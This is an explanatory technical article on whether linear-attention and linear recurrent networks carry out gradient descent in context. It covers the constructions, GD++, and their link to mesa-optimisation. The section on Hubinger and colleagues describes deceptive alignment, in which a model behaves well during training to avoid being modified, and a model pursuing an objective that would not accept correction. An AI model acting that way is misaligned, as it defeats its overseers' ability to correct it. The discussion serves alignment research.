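# Do linear-attention and linear recurrent networks learn to optimise at inference time? The evidence and its bearing on mesa-optimisation

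## In-context learning, linear attention and the idea of a mesa-optimiser

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to get better at a task from examples in its input, without any change to its weights. For example, a language model may answer a question better when the prompt includes a few worked examples. Several research groups have argued that, at least in small networks, the improvement comes from an optimisation algorithm that the network runs as it reads, fitting a simple model to the examples and then applying it to the next item. The best-understood cases involve linear attention, a simplified form of the attention mechanism in the Transformer, the standard architecture for language models. AI safety researchers had already named a trained model that itself optimises a "mesa-optimiser", and in 2019 they set out reasons to worry about such models.

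### Learning from the prompt

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. During training, a version of gradient descent adjusts the model's weights, often billions of numbers, so that the model assigns more probability to the tokens that actually come next in a large body of text. This task is called next-token prediction. Gradient descent changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the prediction error. After training, the weights stay fixed.

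Suppose a user types "2 → 6, 5 → 15, 4 →". The right continuation is 12. The model's weights don't encode that this list triples its numbers, since the next user's list may double them. The model has to infer the rule from the two pairs in the prompt.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, measured the effect in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. On the trivia questions of the TriviaQA benchmark, it scored 64.3% with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one, and 71.2% with as many as the prompt could reasonably hold, with no change to the weights. They described training as an outer loop that builds up a broad set of skills, and used the name in-context learning for an inner loop that takes place within one pass over the input. They left open whether the model learns a new task in the inner loop or merely recognises one from training.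 For example, a model trained on many multiplication tables may only need to identify which table the prompt comes from. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, lists Bayesian inference, gradient descent, linear regression and meta-learning (learning how to learn) among the interpretations that researchers have since proposed.

### Attention without the softmax

To see how a network could learn anything with frozen weights, one has to look at how it carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a Transformer, attention does this. Each token enters an attention layer as a vector $x_t$, and three trained matrices turn that vector into three others: a key $k_t = W_K x_t$, which is what the token is stored under; a value $v_t = W_V x_t$, which is what is stored; and a query $q_t = W_Q x_t$, which the layer uses to look things up. The layer compares the current query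 with every key so far and returns a weighted average of the values:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} \exp(k_j^\top q_t)}.$$

The formula for the weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ is the softmax. It makes the weights positive and add up to one, and it exaggerates the differences between scores, so a key that matches the query well gets most of the weight. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017), which introduced the Transformer, also divides each score by the square root of the key's dimension, but this does not matter here. To weight keys this precisely, the layer must store every past key and value and go through all of them again for each new token, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length.

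Now take the softmax away and use the raw scores as weights. Each score $k_i^\top q_t$ is a single number, so it can move to the other side of $v_i$, and the query then comes out of the sum:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t.$$

The bracket no longer contains the query. It is a matrix of fixed size, and the layer can build it up one token at a time:

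$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad S_0 = 0, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t.$$

This is linear attention. The regrouping fails with softmax because the exponential of the key-query product cannot be written as a dot product of two finite-dimensional vectors, one depending only on the key and the other only on the query.

In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) derived this recurrent form and concluded that transformers with linear attention are recurrent neural networks, or RNNs. An RNN reads a sequence while updating an internal state of constant size. In the classical version the new state is $\sigma(A s_{t-1} + B x_t)$, where $A$ and $B$ are trained matrices and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. Without $\sigma$ the network becomes a linear RNN, and Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, point out that the recurrence for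 $S_t$ has this form, with a matrix in place of the usual vector. The new state is linear in the old state but not in the tokens, since $v_t k_t^\top$ multiplies two projections of the same token. Without that multiplication the layer could not store associations. State-space models such as Mamba belong to the same family. Mamba-2 multiplies the old state by a factor $\lambda_t$ between 0 and 1 before adding the new term, so older information fades.

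Removing the softmax limits how many values the layer can store and recall exactly. If all keys have length one and are orthogonal to each other, a query equal to $k_i$ returns exactly $v_i$, because every other term in the sum vanishes. But a $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ such keys, and beyond that number, retrieving one value also brings back parts of others. Katharopoulos and colleagues, who kept the scores positive and normalised them, reported quality close to that of ordinary Transformers on image generation and speech recognition, with generation up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. Irie and Gershman, drawing on five more years of results, judge that this plain form mostly lags well behind softmax attention, though better update rules have narrowed the gap, such as the delta rule, which corrects the state using its own prediction error.

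The idea is older than the Transformer. *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories* (Schmidhuber, 1992) proposed a pair of networks in which the first learns to make rapid, context-dependent changes to the second's weights, so that those weights serve as short-term memory. In a companion conference paper, *Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991), the slow network set each change as a product of two of its outputs, which is $v_t k_t^\top$ written entry by entry. In one demonstration, the system learned to remember which of three slots a driver had parked in. These early experiments passed the sum through a squashing function, so the recurrence was not yet linear. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag et al., 2021) showed that linear attention is formally equivalent to the fast-weight systems of the early 1990s, and that the finite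 matrix limits how much it can remember. The state matrix $S_t$ is therefore also called the fast weights. The trained matrices $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_Q$ are the slow weights, which are fixed after training and determine how the fast weights change with each token.

That vocabulary suggests learning. The layer builds a matrix that maps keys to values from the text it is reading, so the matrix is a small linear model with temporary weights. *MesaNet* (2025), which presents a layer of this kind, describes the map as learned from the data in context.

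Some released language models also mix linear-attention or state-space layers with a smaller number of softmax layers. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, name Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Granite 4.0 as examples. The Qwen3.5 models have three linear layers for every softmax layer, and the Granite models in the study have four softmax layers out of forty. When Zeng and colleagues removed only the earliest linear layer, the models' accuracy at looking up an entry in a short list fell to 0.05 or less, even though every softmax layer was still in place.

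### Linear regression as the test case

To say that a layer "learns" in its state matrix is cheap unless one can name the algorithm and check it. Most of the work on this question therefore uses a task for which the algorithms are centuries old and the best answer has a formula. Linear regression starts from $N$ pairs of inputs and targets, $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_N, y_N)$, and looks for a matrix $W$ such that $W x_i$ comes close to $y_i$. The usual measure of failure is the squared-error loss

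$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W x_i - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $W$ to

$$W - \eta \nabla L(W) = W + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i} (y_i - W x_i)\, x_i^\top ,$$

so each example pulls $W$ in proportion to the error that remains on it.

The least-squares solution is the $W$ with the smallest loss of all, and it has a closed form whenever the second sum below has an inverse:

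$$W^{*} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1} .$$

The tripling list gives a one-dimensional regression problem with inputs 2 and 5 and targets 6 and 15. The first sum is $6 \cdot 2 + 15 \cdot 5 = 87$, the second is $4 + 25 = 29$, and the solution is $87/29 = 3$. Gradient descent approaches this solution gradually. Starting from $W = 0$ with $\eta = 0.05$, the first step gives $W = 2.175$ and a prediction of 8.7 for the input 4, and the second gives $W$ of about 2.77 and a prediction of 11.1. Because the problem has only one dimension, a learning rate of $2/29$ would have reached 3 in one step. When inputs have many dimensions, a single rate rarely suits every direction, and plain gradient descent needs many steps.

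When the examples are few or noisy, statisticians add a penalty on large entries of $W$. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, use half the total squared error plus $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert W \rVert^2$, which puts $I/\lambda$ inside the inverse, where $I$ is the identity matrix:

$$W_\lambda = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i x_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\Big)^{-1} .$$

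With $\lambda = 1$ the example gives $87/30 = 2.9$, slightly short of the true rule. This is the regularised least-squares solution.

Each of these formulas contains the sum $\sum y_i x_i^\top$, which a linear-attention layer also accumulates if its keys are the inputs and its values are the targets. Much of the theory is based on this correspondence.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) turned regression into a test of in-context learning. They drew a new random $W$ for every training sequence, put the input–target pairs into the context, and trained the network to predict the target for one further input. Because each sequence had a different rule, the trained weights could hold only a procedure for finding the answer. Linear attention suits such studies because removing the softmax lets researchers write down the in-context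 loss explicitly, as *Context Collapse* (2026) explains. On this task, a single linear head (one set of key, value and query matrices) does at least as well as two softmax heads. How far results from such a simple setting apply to language is a separate question.

### Optimisers inside optimisers

The abstract of *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* states that trained Transformers "become mesa-optimizers". The term comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser as a system that is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar for elements that score highly on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A system can behave well or improve with practice without meeting this definition.

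The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on its outward behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it doesn't search for anything. The optimiser is the person who went through possible designs and picked one that worked. Most image classifiers are like the bottle cap in that they were produced by optimisation but do none themselves. A network that compared possible plans and chose the one with the best predicted outcome would qualify as an optimiser.

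Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure, usually gradient descent, the base optimiser, and the loss or reward by which it selects weights the base objective. If the trained model is itself an optimiser, it is a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below", as the counterpart of "meta"), and the objective it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. The term "mesa-optimiser" describes the algorithm that the whole network carries out and does not imply a little agent hidden inside it.

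Why would training produce such a thing? Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy model. Suppose the base optimiser has a budget of $P$ units of optimisation to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own solution. It can prepare solutions in advance, or it can spend $f(x)$ on building an algorithm that does $x$ units of optimisation by itself whenever it runs. Each situation then receives

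$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

units in total. As $N$ grows, advance preparation spreads ever thinner, while $x$ counts in full every time. They admitted that the model rests on questionable simplifications. Still, regression with a new $W$ in every sequence is close to its extreme case. They also expected a memory that persists from step to step, as in a recurrent network, to make mesa-optimisation easier, and they thought that research on networks trained to learn for themselves had come closest to producing it.

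They worried that "safety properties of the base optimizer may not transfer to the mesa-optimizer". Programmers write the base objective and can examine it, but the mesa-objective is whatever the base optimiser found that scored well in training. Many different objectives can score equally well there, and after training the model's output depends only on the mesa-objective. In their example, an agent learns to reach the doors of a maze, and during training all the doors happen to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and scattered red objects, the second agent will still navigate competently, but to the red objects instead of the doors. A safety measure could fail in the same way. Even if a base objective would make an agent accept correction from its programmers, a model trained on that objective might pursue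 a different one that would not.

Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective agree with the base objective, and outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective agree with what the programmers want. Hubinger and colleagues compared the inner problem to evolution, which selected humans for reproductive success but produced people who may choose to have no children, though they meant this only as an evocative analogy. The worst case they considered was deceptive alignment, in which a capable model with a different objective behaves well during training because it predicts that bad behaviour would lead to its modification. They described their work as speculative and wrote that the systems of 2019 contained no dangerous mesa-optimisers. They also conceded that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one.

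A few years later, in-context learning researchers adopted the word, and the two literatures have been mixed together since. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on the governance of advanced AI, presents mesa-optimisation as a basic problem for alignment and then moves directly to studies of learning in the forward pass, as if these pursued the same hypothesis. It may be too hasty to treat them as the same. Do networks with linear attention or a linear recurrence learn an optimiser through ordinary training, or do they only behave as if they had one? If they do learn one, is an algorithm that reduces squared error on the numbers in its input the kind that matters for safety? Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about optimisers whose objectives and methods generalise to the real world.

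## Constructions: attention weights that carry out gradient descent

A construction is a set of hand-chosen weights that makes a network carry out a given algorithm. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues gave a construction for one step of gradient descent that needs only one linear-attention layer with one head. Such a layer can accumulate the sum needed for a gradient step on a regression problem and, with the right key, value and query matrices, it outputs the prediction of a linear model after that step. Several later papers build on this construction.

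### One layer, one gradient step

Suppose the context holds $N$ input–target pairs. Each token stacks an input on top of its target, $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$. One more token, the query token, holds a test input $x_q$ and a placeholder in the slot for the missing target. The layer changes every token by

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_j).$$

Compared with the formula for linear attention given earlier, a fourth trained matrix $P$ multiplies the output, and the layer adds the result to the token instead of replacing it (a residual connection, which is standard in Transformers). Every token also sees all $N$ pairs, including those that come after it. Von Oswald and colleagues chose these matrices, written in blocks for the input part and the target part:

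$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N} I .$$

$W_0$ is the starting point of the linear model, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Both are part of the slow weights.

The key and query matrices keep the input and drop the target, so $k_i = (x_i, 0)$ and $q_j = (x_j, 0)$, and the score $k_i^\top q_j$ is the dot product $x_i^\top x_j$. The value is $v_i = (0,\; W_0 x_i - y_i)$, which is the error of the starting model on example $i$. The input part of each token therefore stays as it was, and the target part becomes

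$$y_j + \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top x_j \;=\; y_j - \Delta W x_j, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (W_0 x_i - y_i)\, x_i^\top .$$

This $\Delta W$ is exactly the change that one gradient step on the squared-error loss makes to $W_0$. If the placeholder in the query token is $-W_0 x_q$, the layer turns it into $-(W_0 + \Delta W)x_q$. A final projection matrix can then reverse the sign to give the updated model's prediction. This is Proposition 1 of the paper.

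With a zero start, $W_0 = 0$, the placeholder is zero and the prediction is

$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q).$$

Other matrices also work, because the output depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$. Multiplying one product by a nonzero number and dividing the other by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

Here is an example with two-dimensional inputs, three pairs, the query $x_q = (2,1)$, a zero start and $\eta = 1$.

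| Input $x_i$ | Target $y_i$ | Score $x_i^\top x_q$ | Score times target | Target after the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Linear attention adds up the fourth column and divides by $N$, which gives $(4 - 1 + 3)/3 = 2$. Gradient descent first computes the new weights, $\frac{1}{3}\big[2\,(1,0) - (0,1) + (1,1)\big] = (1, 0)$, which also predict 2 for the input $(2,1)$. The two calculations contain the same multiplications in a different order. In the recurrent form of the layer, the relevant block of the state matrix holds $(-3, 0)$ after the three pairs, and multiplying this by $-\eta/N$ gives the new weight vector.

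The answer is still wrong, though. The weights $(2,-1)$ fit all three pairs exactly, so they are the least-squares solution, and they predict 3.

### Changing the targets and leaving the weights alone

A Transformer passes tokens from one layer to the next, and it does not pass on the state matrix. So where does the learning go? The loss after a gradient step is

$$L(W_0 + \Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert (W_0 + \Delta W)x_i - y_i \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W_0 x_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i) \rVert^2 .$$

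The left-hand form updates the weights and keeps the old targets, while the right-hand form keeps the old weights and changes the targets to $y_i - \Delta W x_i$, which the layer writes into the tokens. Both forms give the same loss, so changing the targets has the same effect on the loss as changing the weights. If the weights start at zero, the new targets are the residuals, which are the differences between the original targets and the model's predictions after the update. In the example, they are 1, −1 and 0 (the last column of the table).

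A second layer with the same matrices can take a second gradient step because it fits the residuals. It adds $(1 \cdot 2 - 1 \cdot 1 + 0 \cdot 3)/3 = 1/3$ to the prediction, which becomes 2.33. Two ordinary gradient steps give the weights $(4/3, -1/3)$ and the same prediction. A third layer brings the prediction to 2.56. In general, $K$ stacked layers take $K$ steps, and their contributions add up in the query token.

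Convergence is slow even in this tiny problem. The gap to the correct answer is 1 after the first layer and shrinks by only a third with each further layer, so it takes thirteen layers to come within 0.01. The reason lies in the eigenvalues of $XX^\top$, where $X$ is the matrix whose columns are the inputs. They are 3 in the direction $(1,1)$ and 1 in the direction $(1,-1)$. A step of size 1 closes the whole gap in the first direction but only a third of the gap in the second, and a step three times as large would overshoot badly in the first. Plain gradient descent needs many steps when the condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is large.

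### Preconditioning and GD++

One remedy is to put a matrix other than the identity into the query–key product. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, gave layer $\ell$ its own matrix $A_\ell$, so that the score becomes $x_i^\top A_\ell x_q$. They proved that $L$ such layers, starting from zero, take the steps

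$$w_{\ell+1} = w_\ell - A_\ell \nabla L(w_\ell).$$

If $A_\ell$ is a multiple of the identity, this is plain gradient descent. Otherwise it is preconditioned gradient descent, which can take a different step size in each direction. In the example, the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the scores into 3, 0 and 3, and a single layer then outputs $(2 \cdot 3 - 1 \cdot 0 + 1 \cdot 3)/3 = 3$, the least-squares answer.

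However, this $A$ is the inverse of $XX^\top/3$ for these particular inputs. Because $A$ belongs to the slow weights, a trained network must use the same $A$ for every context, so $A$ can suit the inputs that are typical in training but not the specific inputs in a prompt.

GD++, which von Oswald and colleagues introduced because trained networks with several layers outdid plain gradient descent, computes its correction from the context. Each layer transforms the inputs as well as the targets:

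$$x_j \leftarrow H(X)\,x_j, \qquad H(X) = I - \gamma XX^\top .$$

No extra layer or head is needed. It is enough to change two blocks of the construction:

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0 \\ W_0 & -I \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} -\gamma I & 0 \\ 0 & \frac{\eta}{N} I \end{pmatrix}.$$

The values now contain the inputs too, so the attention sum produces $\sum_i x_i (x_i^\top x_j) = XX^\top x_j$ in the input part of the token and, as before, a gradient step in the target part.

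The transformation turns an eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $XX^\top$ into $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones as long as $\gamma\lambda$ stays below 1. With $\gamma = 1/6$, the eigenvalues 3 and 1 in the example become 0.75 and 0.69, so one step size now suits both directions. If one layer only transforms the inputs and the next takes a gradient step of size 4, the resulting model has weights of about $(1.89, -0.89)$ in terms of the original inputs, close to the solution $(2,-1)$. Without the transformation, a first step from zero leaves the second weight at zero, whatever the step size.

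In a larger example with 25 random ten-dimensional inputs, von Oswald and colleagues found eigenvalues between 0.097 and 7.712 across 10,000 tasks. At $\gamma = 0.099$, which they read off a trained network, the formula puts all the new eigenvalues between about 0.095 and 1.5, so the worst condition number falls from roughly 80 to 16. They offered this as a heuristic explanation of why GD++ is faster.

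A proof came later. Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, showed that with suitable settings GD++ comes within a relative error $\epsilon$ of the least-squares prediction in

$$O(\log \kappa + \log\log(1/\epsilon))$$

layers, where $\kappa$ is the condition number. For plain gradient descent the number of steps grows in proportion to $\kappa$ and to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The double logarithm means that, once the method is close, each further layer roughly multiplies the number of correct digits. Such rates are typical of second-order methods like Newton's, which use the curvature of the loss and not only its slope.

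A layer that computes only products of its inputs can do this because each GD++ layer applies its formula to inputs that earlier layers have already transformed. The power of $XX^\top$ therefore triples with each transformation, reaching three after one and nine after two, whereas $K$ steps of plain gradient descent reach powers of about $K$. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) contains a related construction in which one Transformer layer computes one iteration of Newton's method, with the same rate.

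### Predicting the next item in a sequence

Language models predict the next item in a sequence and don't receive ready-made input–target pairs. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues adapted the one-step construction to sequences of vectors $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in which a hidden linear rule produces each vector from the one before. The layer has to estimate a matrix $\Phi$ such that $\Phi s_i$ comes close to $s_{i+1}$. At position $t$, the available data give the loss

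$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert s_{i+1} - \Phi s_i \rVert^2 .$$

Every earlier vector is the input of one training pair and, except for $s_1$, the target of another. The construction assumes that the token at position $t$ has three parts,

$$e_t = [\,\Phi_0 s_t,\; s_t,\; s_{t-1}\,],$$

namely a first guess at the next vector, the current vector and the previous one. The matrices are

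$$PW_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \eta I & -\eta \Phi_0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_K^\top W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & I & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query–key product compares the third part of an earlier token with the second part of the current one, so the score of token $i$ is $s_{i-1}^\top s_t$. The value is $\eta(s_i - \Phi_0 s_{i-1})$, the starting model's error on the transition from $s_{i-1}$ to $s_i$. Summed up to position $t$, these terms give $-\eta \nabla L_t(\Phi_0)\, s_t$, and the residual connection adds this to the first guess:

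$$\Phi_0 s_t \;\longrightarrow\; \Phi_1 s_t, \qquad \Phi_1 = \Phi_0 - \eta \nabla L_t(\Phi_0).$$

The first part of the token now contains the next-item prediction after one gradient step, and the other two parts are unchanged. The layer does this at all positions in parallel, using a separate loss for each position.

The same learning rate applies to all these losses, even though the losses at later positions sum over more pairs. For example, in the sequence 1, 2, 4, each number is twice the one before. With $\Phi_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.2$, the gradient step at the third position gives $\Phi = 0.2\,(2 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 2) = 2$ and the correct prediction, 8. At the second position, only one pair is available, so the step gives $\Phi = 0.4$ and the prediction is 0.8 instead of 4.

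The three-part token is a strong assumption, since a sequence normally arrives one item per token. An earlier layer can supply the missing part by token binding. If each token also includes a positional encoding, an attention head can match the query at each position with the key of a particular neighbour and copy that neighbour's contents. Von Oswald and colleagues had already given such weights for regression data in which inputs and targets arrive as separate tokens. Here, a head that copies from the previous position puts $s_{t-1}$ in the same token as $s_t$.

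### Many layers under a causal mask

Next-item prediction also complicates stacking layers. It requires a causal mask, which prevents a token from seeing later ones, because otherwise the model could copy the answer. With the mask, the first layer updates each token with a different $\Phi$, fitted only to the data up to that token. The remaining errors that a second layer sums therefore come from different values of $\Phi$, and their sum is no longer the gradient of one loss at one point. Von Oswald and colleagues describe the resulting algorithm as biased and expect it to be slower than true multi-step gradient descent.

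Their alternative, Proposition 2, puts off the gradient step until the last layer and uses the earlier layers to prepare the query. Let $X_t$ be the matrix with columns $s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$. For these data, the regularised least-squares prediction is

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t-1} s_{i+1} s_i^\top\Big)\, \tilde s_t, \qquad \tilde s_t = \big(X_t X_t^\top + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\big)^{-1} s_t .$$

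Starting from zero, a one-step layer computes the sum on the left. One ordinary gradient step therefore gives the exact regularised solution if the network can replace the query $s_t$ with $\tilde s_t$. The inverse is difficult to compute because linear attention can only multiply and add.

A series gets around this. Write $A$ for the matrix inside the inverse. If all its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 2, then

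$$A^{-1}s_t = s_t + (I - A)s_t + (I-A)^2 s_t + \cdots,$$

and cutting the series off after $k$ terms gives an approximation that improves with $k$. The network can compute it step by step. It starts with $\tilde s^{(0)} = s_t$ and repeats

$$\tilde s^{(k+1)} = \tilde s^{(k)} + \alpha\,\big(s_t - A\,\tilde s^{(k)}\big).$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this reproduces the series, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes the method converge when the eigenvalues are larger than 2. Each iteration takes one layer. Apart from scaled addition, it requires only the product $X_t X_t^\top \tilde s^{(k)} = \sum_i s_i\,(s_i^\top \tilde s^{(k)})$, which is linear attention with the original vectors as both keys and values and the current approximation as the query. The tokens also carry the previous approximation $\tilde s^{(k-1)}$, which allows Chebyshev iteration, a faster variant with a momentum term.

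In the regression example without a penalty, $A = XX^\top$ has eigenvalues 3 and 1, so the plain series would diverge, but scaling with $\alpha = 1/2$ makes it converge. Starting from the query $(2,1)$, the next approximations are $(0.5, -0.5)$, $(1.25, 0.25)$ and $(0.875, -0.125)$, approaching $(1,0)$. With zero, one, two, three or four preparatory layers before the final gradient step, the network would predict 6, 1.5, 3.75, 2.63 or 3.19, respectively, approaching the least-squares answer of 3.

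This scheme needs more layers than GD++, since $k$ layers reach only the $k$-th power of $XX^\top$, but it never alters the context vectors, so every position still uses the correct sums. The exact solution still requires infinitely many layers, so von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer, which computes it in a single layer.

### Nonlinear regression, softmax and classification

All of these constructions fit linear models, the only kind that attention without softmax can fit. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that, in any linear Transformer without additional components, the output for the query is a linear function of the query's input at every layer, though the coefficients may depend on the context in complicated ways. They also showed that, even for a target as simple as the square of the first coordinate, the outputs for the context tokens have a cosine similarity to the target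 of at most 0.1, with high probability, when there are many examples.

A full Transformer also contains multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small nonlinear networks that process each token separately. If an MLP turns $x_i$ into features $m(x_i)$ before the attention layer, the same matrices as before take a gradient step on

$$\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert W m(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2 .$$

The model is still linear in $W$ but no longer linear in $x$. Suppose the context contains 1 → 1 and 2 → 4, and the query is 3. The best line through the origin predicts 5.4. If the MLP computes $m(x) = x^2$, the features equal the targets, and the model predicts 9 after a gradient step of suitable size.

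Von Oswald and colleagues tested the scheme on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, which suit it well because $a\sin(x + \rho) = (a\cos\rho)\sin x + (a\sin\rho)\cos x$. If an MLP supplies the features $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, only two linear weights remain to be found. In general, training fixes the features for all contexts, and the gradient step adjusts only the linear model on top of them. The model therefore cannot fit a function that these features cannot express, however many examples the prompt contains.

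The score is now $m(x_i)^\top m(x_q)$, which measures how similar two inputs are after the MLP. If gradient descent starts from zero, the prediction is a sum of the context's targets weighted by this similarity. Statisticians have known this formula as kernel smoothing since the 1960s, and it is not usually described as an optimiser. A single layer can be described equally correctly as kernel smoothing or as a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that the smoothing view applies only to one layer, because the later layers of a deeper network work on residuals and continue to reduce the same loss.

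Softmax attention can approximate the construction with two heads. For small scores, $\exp(a)$ is close to $1 + a$, so a softmax head outputs roughly the linear-attention result plus a constant term. A second head with scores of the opposite sign has the same constant term, so subtracting its output cancels the constant.

For classification, the gradient has the same form as in regression, with the input multiplied by the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) gives linear-attention weights that carry out one step of gradient descent. If the classifier's weights start at zero, all classes are equally probable, so the predicted probabilities contribute the same amount to every class's score and do not affect the prediction. A second step is harder because the errors then depend on a softmax of the current scores, which linear attention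 cannot compute. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) studies multi-layer Transformers with softmax attention for this task.

### A longer construction

At about the same time as the one-layer construction, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, published one for standard Transformers with softmax attention and MLPs. Inputs and targets arrive as separate tokens. The construction treats the network like a simple processor with a few basic operations, such as copying numbers from one token to another, multiplying two stored quantities, and adding them after a linear transformation. Each operation takes one layer. Softmax attention does the copying, with scores so large that nearly all the weight falls on one position. The MLPs do the multiplying, with the help of a property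 of their activation function, the GeLU:

$$\mathrm{GeLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{GeLU}(a) - \mathrm{GeLU}(b) \approx \sqrt{2/\pi}\; ab \qquad \text{for small } a \text{ and } b.$$

A gradient step on one example takes nine operations in sequence. The network copies $x$ next to $y$, computes $w^\top x$, subtracts $y$, multiplies the error by $x$, writes $w$, adds the penalty term, forms the new weight vector $w'$, copies it to the next input, and multiplies the two to get a prediction. The tokens need room for a number of entries proportional to the input dimension $d$. A second construction updates the regularised least-squares solution itself by one example, using a formula for how an inverse changes when one product $x_i x_i^\top$ is added to the matrix. Its tokens need room for about $d^2$ entries.

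Akyürek and colleagues' network stores the weight vector explicitly in the tokens, whereas in the one-layer construction it exists only as a product inside the attention sum. Their network also goes through the examples one at a time, so a pass over $n$ examples takes a number of layers proportional to $n$, while the one-layer construction uses all the examples at once. The two can give different predictions on the same data. On the three pairs above, a pass that corrects the full error on each example in turn moves the weights from $(0,0)$ to $(2,0)$ and then to $(2,-1)$, which already fits the third pair. The prediction is then 3, compared with 2 for one step on all the pairs together.

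### What a construction proves

A construction proves that a network of a certain size can carry out an algorithm, which puts an upper bound on the resources required. For example, one linear-attention layer is enough for a gradient step. Akyürek and colleagues describe their bounds as sufficient to implement "(though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

Almost any computation can be described as gradient descent if the description is loose enough, so it matters which algorithm a proof is about. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a Transformer block gives the same output without its context if one adds a suitable matrix to the first weights of its MLP. Each new token of context then corresponds to a further weight update. This holds for any prompt and any weights, including random ones from before training. Writing the updates as gradient steps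 requires no further assumption, as Dherin and colleagues note, because any series of changes $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$ is gradient descent on some linear loss that changes from step to step. The network also never computes these updates. Propositions 1 and 2 are stronger because they fix the loss in advance as the squared error on the examples in the context, and the layer's own sums produce its gradient. Dherin and colleagues also derive the same least-squares step from their framework, using linear attention with specially chosen weights, and call the result an existence proof.

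Vladymyrov and colleagues' theorem about linear models differs in that it holds for all possible weights. Every layer of a linear Transformer trained on regression will contain something like a linear model, because the architecture allows nothing else. Finding one is therefore weak evidence that training has produced a learning algorithm. Stronger evidence has to come from how the linear model changes from layer to layer and whether those changes reduce the error on the context.

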